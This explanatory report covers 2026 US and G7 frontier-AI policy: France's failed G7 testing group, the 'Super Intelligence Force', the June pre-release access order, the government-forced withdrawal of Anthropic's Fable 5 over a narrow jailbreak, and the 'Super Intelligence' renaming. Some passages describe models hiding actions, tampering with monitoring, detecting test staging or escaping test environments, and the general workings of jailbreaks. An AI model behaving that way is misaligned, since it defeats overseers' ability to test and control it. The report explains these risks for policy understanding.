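# Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" and the rejected G7 group for testing frontier AI

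## The November 2026 dispute and the terms it turns on

In the autumn of 2026 France tried to persuade the other members of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced democracies, to set up a working group on the most powerful AI models. Governments in the group would have assessed how safe those models are and told one another about risks and incidents. On 4 November Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, told a committee of the French Senate that the plan had failed because the United States preferred its own approach. A White House official responded that the French idea would create needless bureaucracy, and pointed to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Donald Trump had created a month earlier to coordinate federal policy on AI. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's official name for all artificial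 intelligence, so the title does not refer to machines that outthink humans.)

The idea that the Force is America's alternative to the G7 group rests on that one official's remark. Politico reported it on 4 or 5 November without naming the speaker, and Κουνέλη (2026), in *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, retold the story in Greek on the evening of the 5th. In that account, the official praised the Force for bringing government and industry together to speed up innovation and put AI models to use safely. This describes domestic work, and the official did not claim, at least in Κουνέλη's account, that the Force would examine models alongside other governments. The hearing is better supported, since Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026) gives the same date and identifies the committee as the one for economic affairs.

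No known founding document of the Force presents it as a substitute for a G7 group. Trump announced it on 4 October in a social media post. In the passage quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he gave it the job of coordinating "the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead. Other early descriptions also give it a domestic role. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, described the Force as the means of carrying out the White House accord, the voluntary safety commitments that Trump and six companies had signed on 29 September. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, stressed its task of reconciling factions in the Cabinet.

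The timing also doesn't support the idea that Trump built the Force in response to France's plan. By 20 September, he had already surprised the industry with plans for an AI task force, according to *Заявление Трампа об ИИ потрясло индустрию. Компании ищут тайный смысл* (2026), ИноСМИ's Russian translation of a Politico article. Two days later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken with his G7 counterparts that day about an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). France may have raised its plan privately before then, so the dates don't rule this out.

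### How the G7 works

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The G7 has no founding treaty, headquarters, permanent staff or power to compel its members, so each government decides whether to carry out its ministers' promises under its own laws. A French-designed working group would have had the same limits, even if all seven members had joined.

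One G7 member holds the presidency each calendar year, hosts the meetings, proposes the agenda and drafts the texts. France holds it in 2026. The United States follows in 2027, as the G7 digital ministers (2026) noted at the end of their Paris declaration of 29 May. From January, the government that turned down the French group will propose the G7's agenda.

Members act by consensus, and reaching it involves much bargaining over wording. In the May declaration, for example, the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States, CP24 (2026) reported, and negotiators kept it in the final text only as a matter of energy consumption. A member that dislikes a subject can often narrow how the text covers it this way without blocking the whole document.

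A G7 meeting can produce a joint statement or a chair's summary, and the difference is important in this dispute. A joint statement is issued in the name of all the members, who have all approved its text. The May declaration begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", and the UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) page describes it as agreed at the G7. The presiding country issues a chair's summary in its own name, without the other members' approval. Presidencies use one when members cannot agree, sometimes on only one subject. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders could not approve a general communiqué but did agree on a joint statement on AI.

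France issued a chair's summary after the G7's digital ministers met by video on 20 October. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, worked from the Japanese government's translation and pointed out that France had worded the key passage loosely. It said that members had been able to consider several ways of coordinating better, one of which was a dedicated high-level group. This wording does not show that the United States consented, or who objected. The main evidence on who objected is Le Hénanff's statement to the senators that the United States was not willing, at this stage, to issue a joint statement with the other six.

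The United States was still willing to agree to some joint texts. Less than a week after her hearing, the foreign ministers of the G7 (2026), including the American one, met in Paris and issued a joint declaration.

### Frontier models, and three ways of checking on them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose that status within months, without changing, as competitors release better ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models in June 2026, when Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, described them as the company's most advanced. Because these models are general-purpose, the same model that drafts letters may also be able to write attack code or answer questions about pathogens. Its developer cannot list in advance everything it can do, so someone has to test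 it to find out.

France's October summary, as 春夏冬 relayed it, divided the risks into two groups. The first group comes from the model itself and includes weak cybersecurity and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The second comes from people who misuse the model for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. Safety testing measures what a model can do and how it behaves, to judge the harm it could cause. The method depends on which of these risks the testers are looking for.

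Capability tests give the model hard tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and compare its results with those of skilled people. Testers often want a version with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal can look like an inability. Even then, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of it. Behaviour tests give the model work in a staged situation and record whether it oversteps its instructions, hides what it has done or tampers with monitoring. But the model may detect the staging and behave better than it would elsewhere. In safeguard tests, people try to trick the model into giving help it should refuse, and record how much effort that takes.

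All of this can happen before release, when a bad result can still delay the launch or change the product, and it can continue afterwards. According to 春夏冬, the ministers' October discussion covered steps that developers could take at every stage, both before a model reaches the market and while it is there.

An audit, by contrast, examines the company and may not involve questioning the model at all. An external auditor, an outside firm or body that the company hires, reads procedures, samples records and interviews staff to find out whether the company's safety controls work. The auditor might check, for example, whether staff ran the required tests before the last launch, who can switch off a safeguard, and whether anybody notices when that happens.

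In incident reporting, a company tells a government, or one government tells another, about something that has gone wrong or nearly has. Its usefulness depends on details such as what counts as an incident, how quickly the report has to arrive and whether the office that receives it may pass it on.

Coverage of the November dispute easily confuses capability tests, audits and incident reports, because "safety" and "evaluation" can refer to any of them. Suppose a company is about to release a model that can break into hospital networks. A capability test could find that skill before the release. An auditor could still give the company a clean report if its own rules didn't require the test and its staff followed those rules. An incident report would come only after the first hospital had lost its systems. Le Hénanff was also ambiguous when she said that the Americans had asked the others to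 wait for the results of their own evaluation, which could mean tests of particular models or a review of American policy.

Κουνέλη described the French plan as covering the assessment of models and the exchange of information on risks and incidents, and did not mention audits of companies. It is less clear how much testing the group would have done. In May the ministers had promised only discussions on making "AI risk assessment frameworks" easier to understand and compare across countries. In October, according to 春夏冬, France favoured drawing on the work of existing national bodies and of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Both passages suggest that governments would have compared methods and results; a joint G7 laboratory seems less likely.

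The G7 already has a reporting scheme under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its 2023 presidency. Developers voluntarily describe how they follow an international code of conduct, and the public can read their answers. 春夏冬 counted 19 organisations in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 in the revised version of October 2026. Outsiders can compare these companies' accounts of their own practices, but the scheme does not test any model.

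### The American offices

Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The director oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies and advises the president on their work.

The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its staff know how to break into networks, so the agency is an obvious source of expertise on how well a model can hack.

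The Commerce Department office that tests AI models for the government was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in July, when its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's place in the government is changing along with its name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from the news site The Information, reported that on 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They were to report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November the Associated Press, in a story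 PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), found that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and raised concerns about the centre's independence. A tester that answers to the people who make AI policy may find it harder to deliver results they dislike. Neither account puts the centre under Clayton, so counting its tests as the Force's work would be a mistake without further evidence.

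### Main events, May to December 2026

- 29 May: the G7's digital ministers issue their joint declaration in Paris.
- June: Trump orders the June framework, a voluntary scheme that gives the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release.
- 12 June: Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, because a US order bars non-Americans from using them.
- 17 June: G7 leaders, meeting at Evian in France, pledge closer coordination on advanced AI and discuss giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto also records a unanimous agreement there on impartial evaluations and common assessment standards.
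- 20 September: Trump's plan for an AI task force is public by this date.
- 22 September: Solomon discusses an AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts.
- 25 September: Washington refuses to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models to independent evaluation, Saillofest (2026), in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*, reports. The same day Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, discusses Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is".
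- 29 September: Trump and six companies sign the White House accord, and Trump orders federal agencies to use the name "Super Intelligence".
- 4 October: Trump formally creates the Force.
- 20 October: the G7's digital ministers meet by video and France issues its chair's summary. On the same day DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that American diplomats must adopt the new term.
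- 4 November: Le Hénanff tells the Senate committee that the G7 plan has failed.
- 9–10 November: G7 foreign ministers, including the American one, meet in Paris and issue a joint declaration.
- December: Le Hénanff's proposed date for reopening the talks, in the last month of France's presidency.

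## June 2026: Washington gains early access to frontier models and allies ask for a share

Donald Trump campaigned on repealing Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and did so once in office. The order was fairly modest. It placed only two main kinds of rule on AI and cloud companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. But one model's skill at hacking led Trump's administration to start changing course. By the summer of 2026, it was examining frontier models before most customers could use them, and it had twice intervened in who those customers could be.

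In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. The company gave it only to a small group of chosen users. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described Fable as having the same underlying capabilities as Mythos, with more guardrails and safety filters. Anthropic rated the current version, Mythos 5, as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

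A model like this is as useful to defenders as to attackers, since both begin by searching for the same flaws. A hospital that can run it early has a chance to patch its systems before a criminal gets a similar model. A head start of a few weeks is therefore very useful, and most of the June policy concerns how long it should be and who should get it.

Trump had planned to sign a tougher version of the order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The White House had already invited technology executives to the Oval Office. According to an analysis on the legal and security site Lawfare, the cancellation came hours before the ceremony, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders. The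 most prominent objection was that the order would slow American developers in their race with China. A narrower concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Trump signed the order twelve days later. By then, the government's period of early access had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

### What the order of 2 June provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), formally Executive Order 14409, deals with frontier models in its third section. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme. The Commerce Department, whose centre had run the government's tests of frontier models until then, only had to be consulted, as did White House officials.

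The agencies' first task was to create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests with a common scoring method, to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not explain the secrecy, but if the tests were published, a developer could train a model to pass them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn what American officials fear most. The secrecy also means that outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. Developers and researchers see the assessments only where the government thinks it appropriate.

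The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. A developer may ask for a decision on a model it is still building. The order does not specify how a developer could contest the decision.

The threshold measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that hid its actions from its operators, would not meet the definition unless it was also good at hacking. France's autumn proposal covered all of these dangers, so even an ally with full access to the June framework's results would have learned about only some of them.

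Under the order, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public launch. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to everybody on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August. News reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), generally placed the 30 days before the public release instead. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply with the order.

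The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define "trusted partners", but the stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An earlier passage on providing cyber tools and covered models for defence names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order does not mention allied governments.

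A separate provision directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. This information sharing is useful, but it covers only flaws in ordinary software. The order has no provision for reporting an AI model that has escaped its test environment or deceived its operators.

The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section. The order's general provisions preserve departments' existing legal authority, and the Commerce Department already had the power to control exports. A developer reading the disclaimer in early June might have missed this and concluded that the government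 could look at a model but could not stop it.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

Ten days after the signing, the department used that power. Export controls let a government restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software or know-how to foreigners, and American rules can treat a transfer to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Blocking users by location would not have been enough, because location does not reveal nationality. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that day and left its other models running.

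The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

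Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get around a safeguard in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and the company itself had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The company conceded that somebody probably would one day. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new model.

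That account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials said they feared that hostile actors could bypass the guardrails. According to Bove, Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. The requests presumably came before the directive, since they would have had little point afterwards. If so, the government compelled a step that the company had declined to take voluntarily.

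The government restored access in stages. In the last full week of June it let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the restrictions on Fable on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access on 1 July, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounted. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers normally apply that term to a model's goals and values.

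Two things had changed by then. First, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous requests, though it also raised more false alarms during routine coding. Researchers from Commerce's testing centre tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If they thought so of the old ones too, it is harder to see why the model had to come down, though a strong safeguard can still have a specific flaw. The civilian centre did this work even though an earlier order had put the NSA in charge of deciding which models were dangerous.

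Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release to review for weaknesses, and to assign its own research teams to this work. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The company hoped that these steps might offer "the beginning of a template for effective global coordination".

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

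On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced that it would release its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning to open access to everyone that day.

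Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, wrote that the federal government had vetted them. OpenAI complied, but said in the same announcement that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

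The government pulled one company's models and delayed another's without an agreed procedure for either action, because the agencies had not finished writing the voluntary framework.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that the government now runs a "de facto" licensing system. He set it out in the think tank's August article. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on Lawfare in October, treats the system as a fact and asks how it works. He argues that no single step created it, but that the government now sets the standards for models, helps choose who gets them early and decides when the public may have them, all without a statute from Congress. In his account, companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic, and the export controls serve as an implicit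 threat to every later model, even though the order calls participation voluntary.

People with quite different politics agree with him. When Trump signed the order, a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, predicted that it would become an involuntary system of prior approval. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, said the prediction had been correct. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor in August that the administration seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

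The administration rejects this description. The order explicitly disclaims licensing, and officials still call the framework voluntary. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the June order, presents it as a matter of cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and American leadership. On this view, the Fable directive was an ordinary use of national security powers against a specific danger and ended once the danger had passed, while OpenAI agreed to a request.

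Conner's argument about standards is weaker than his others. The secret benchmark determines which models are covered, but nothing in the order requires a model to pass it before release. He also calls the June directive a stark contradiction of the order. It does contradict the order's spirit, but probably not its wording, because the disclaimer is so narrow.

The dispute is mainly about what happens to a company that refuses. The only evidence so far is one suggestive case, in which Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable and then had to. Anthropic had not refused to have the model tested, however. It says the US government was among those that probed Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this did not protect the company three days after release. A licence would have been more useful to Anthropic, because licensing systems normally have published criteria, a decision that the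 applicant can rely on and some means of appeal. The government offered none of these in June. Its power was closer to a veto, which it could use whenever it chose and for reasons it did not have to publish.

Anthropic, whose position fits neither camp neatly, accepted in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted this done under a statute, through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

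### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quoted an official as saying that "the voluntary framework outlined in the June 2nd executive order was complete" and reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed companies on the framework at meetings in Washington and told them that the White House would not publish it. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to Semafor, officials also said they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework. Some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

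Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports a few of the framework's leaked terms. Companies can submit closed models, whose inner workings they keep private, for government review under agreed security conditions. The text also states that it does not restrict open models, which anyone can download and run, once they are released. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Chinese developers have no such wish, so the framework does little about the strong open models they release.

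Even the companies involved seem to have been unsure about important parts of the framework. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cited sources who said it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government, who would review its models and which models were covered. The framework also had no public standard for reporting incidents, whereas exchanging information on incidents was half of what France wanted from the G7 group.

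Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power. It requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) on its website. Two weeks later it narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms on which companies join the cybersecurity clearinghouse, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

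On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them in full. It cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential advice, among other grounds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, from early November, pointed out that the administration had struck an agreement with the nonprofit in September and was now declining to produce the key documents.

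Agencies that withhold records in such a lawsuit usually have to list them. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarises the list in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which describes the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government pointed to a single record on legal authority, a draft executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump had cancelled the first signing.

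The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated 25 June, so the government was clearing partners more than a month before the framework's written rules were complete. OpenAI announced its limited launch the next day, and Mythos went back to American companies the same week, but the list does not identify the model the message concerned. The government said it withheld the records because the partners' names derive from confidential lists of the developers' customers. The candidates therefore seem to come from among the companies' existing customers, which would not rule out a foreign government but hardly suggests a scheme designed for one.

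### The Evian summit

Allied leaders had faced the problem well before these documents existed. When the G7 summit opened at Evian, in the French Alps, on Monday 15 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been offline since the previous Friday. They stayed offline throughout the meeting.

The directive made no exception for allies. Its restrictions on foreign nationals covered a French minister, a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office and a Russian hacker alike. They also covered the British staff of UK AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards only weeks earlier. European governments had worried for some time about depending on American technology companies, but usually because of prices, data or market power. Now a letter from one department in Washington had removed a widely used product from their hospitals, banks and ministries in a single evening. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*,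 a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that the directive showed how much control the United States can exert over any AI company. It also said that the decision on who may use these models was moving from open politics into the narrower domain of national security.

The leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to American models. Trump's order of two weeks before had used the same phrase for organisations that could help to secure critical infrastructure, but at Evian it presumably meant friendly countries, or companies in them. The shared wording may have made the plan easier for the Americans to consider. It also left much unsettled, since a government could be a trusted partner in the Evian sense without appearing on any of the lists that officials in Washington were about to start approving.

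Leaders of AI companies joined the last day of the summit. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a coalition of countries led by the United States. Such a coalition would have given allies a say in return for accepting American leadership. It probably appealed to the companies too, especially Anthropic, which had just lost two products to a procedure it considered opaque. One set of rules agreed among friendly governments would be easier to plan around than separate demands from each, or sudden ones from Washington.

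Canada kept seeking a more formal arrangement. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still discussing a safety organisation with his G7 counterparts in September, which suggests that Evian had settled little.

The G7 Research Group records that the leaders unanimously agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards, which went further than the ministers' promise in May to discuss comparable frameworks. Trump's assent is relevant to what his government told the French in the autumn. But the agreement was not binding, and it did not establish who would carry out the evaluations or on which models. It also gave no government a right to see another's results.

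Access improved over the following weeks through decisions that Washington took alone. When Mythos returned, it went first to American companies and agencies. GPT-5.6 seems to have followed the same pattern, since the Foundation for American Innovation's commentator understood that only a small set of US companies would get it at first. Users abroad regained Fable on 1 July because the Commerce Department had reached terms with Anthropic, and there is no sign that the Evian talks played a part. In July, the government had still not published its framework's procedures, standards or definitions, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August, after the framework was complete, that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain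 did not reply. In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

All of this concerned using models, which is different from testing them. If Germany's cybersecurity agency had received Mythos early as a trusted partner, it could have found and patched security holes in German hospital software. But it would not have learned how the model scored on the NSA's classified benchmark, or what the threshold was. To assess the risks itself, the agency would have needed time with the model before release, probably using a version without safeguards, and some assurance that Washington would listen if it found something alarming.

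Allies were losing one of their few ways to see American test results. Days after Trump signed the June order, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Britain was better placed than most because UK AISI had tested Fable before its launch. But it had done so by working with Anthropic, and nothing agreed at Evian guaranteed it a role in testing the next model. By July the allies were discussing access to American models but had no agreed role in testing them.

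## September 2026: Trump replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"

Trump addressed the United Nations General Assembly in New York on 22 September, while allied governments were still looking for a role in testing frontier models. AI took up only a small part of the speech, which ran to 5,230 words and just under 38 minutes according to Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) led its summary with his defence of the military campaign against Iran. He reached AI about half an hour in, after a passage on immigration.

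Trump began by saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, which he still called artificial intelligence in that sentence, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026) reports that he also compared the case for regulating AI to the case for acting on climate change. He meant this as a criticism, since a year earlier he had told the same assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world".

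Trump complained that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to Nwafor (2026), in *UNGA*. Digi.no's *Amerikanske diplomater har fått ordre om å si SI* gives a longer extract in Norwegian, in which he adds that the intelligence is not fake at all but incredible. He said official American documents would use "super" instead from then on, and he hoped the rest of the world would too. RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that he thought the new term sounded better and called it "much more accurate". The claim about accuracy can be checked against what the two terms mean.

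Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" could cover both a world regulator that can compel compliance and a group of governments that compare test results. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, was more specific when he spoke to the UN Security Council the next day. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, Kratsios argued that governments should avoid creating international structures that could constrain innovation. He also pointed to American work on testing models and coordinating cybersecurity. A voluntary group need not constrain anyone, so his argument did not clearly rule out what France wanted.

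On the day of the speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, sent an email with the subject line "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI" to the staff of the bureau that runs US missions to the UN and other multilateral bodies. He told them to make the switch in "our documents and positions", according to *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026). American representatives were saying "SI" at the Security Council on Wednesday, before the president had signed anything.

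### The order of 29 September

He did so a week later, on the day he signed the White House accord with six companies. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), formally Executive Order 14434, binds executive departments and agencies, but not Congress, the courts, state governments or private companies.

Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer, wrote the next day in *AI by any other name?* that the order requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that is not a statute. The requirement applies to the "maximum extent permitted by law", a common phrase in executive orders, so the old term stays wherever a law requires it.

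The order does not require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts, grants or technical documents, and earlier presidential orders keep their wording. The June order on frontier models therefore still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The renaming also does not change which models that order covers, because coverage depends on a score for hacking ability.

The order uses a definition that Congress had already written for artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section for the national AI programme describes a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, where these influence "real or virtual environments". This definition is so broad that Super Intelligence now includes spam filters, since they predict whether a message is junk and decide where to put it.

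The law stays the same because the definition does. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies covered by federal law, unless Congress amends the statutes. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter, reached the same conclusion in November. Suppose a software company signed a contract with a federal department in 2025 that requires it to disclose any use of AI. The company must still make that disclosure. If the department now sends a questionnaire about the company's "SI tools", the company should list the same products, unless the contract has a narrower definition. It can't refuse to answer on the ground that none of its products are superintelligent.

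This could change, because the order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes. In its alert, Wiley expects these statutes to include the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise federal research and standards work on AI. If Congress defined Super Intelligence as only the most capable models, the hypothetical company would have to keep two lists. If it put the new name on the old definition, little would change. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition as the current one.

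### How agencies have complied

Giella judges that officials have mostly complied, though unevenly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary technical standards, announced within days that it was updating its communications. In October the State Department extended the rule from one bureau to the whole department. Its cable covered emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records, DiMolfetta and Heckman reported.

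On 13 November the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web domain, according to Newsroom America. The Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models had already changed its name.

The State and Energy departments have used both terms. The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, its initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, first calls the project a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced a round of research awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

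These slips are harmless, but shared names can cause more serious confusion. Giella credits recent guidance on corporate compliance to the task force that Jay Clayton leads, but the guidance comes from the Justice Department and seems to be the work of that department's own Super Intelligence Task Force. Even a careful reporter can make this mistake when every federal AI body has "Super Intelligence" in its title, and it would make the Force look more active than it is.

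### The older meaning

The administration's new term recalls an idea that is about sixty years old. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

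Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He tentatively defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom pointed out that a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is clever in only one narrow domain.

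Congress's definition of AI sets no standard of ability, so even a chess program that loses every game counts as Super Intelligence under Trump's order. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes even a chess program that beats the world champion.

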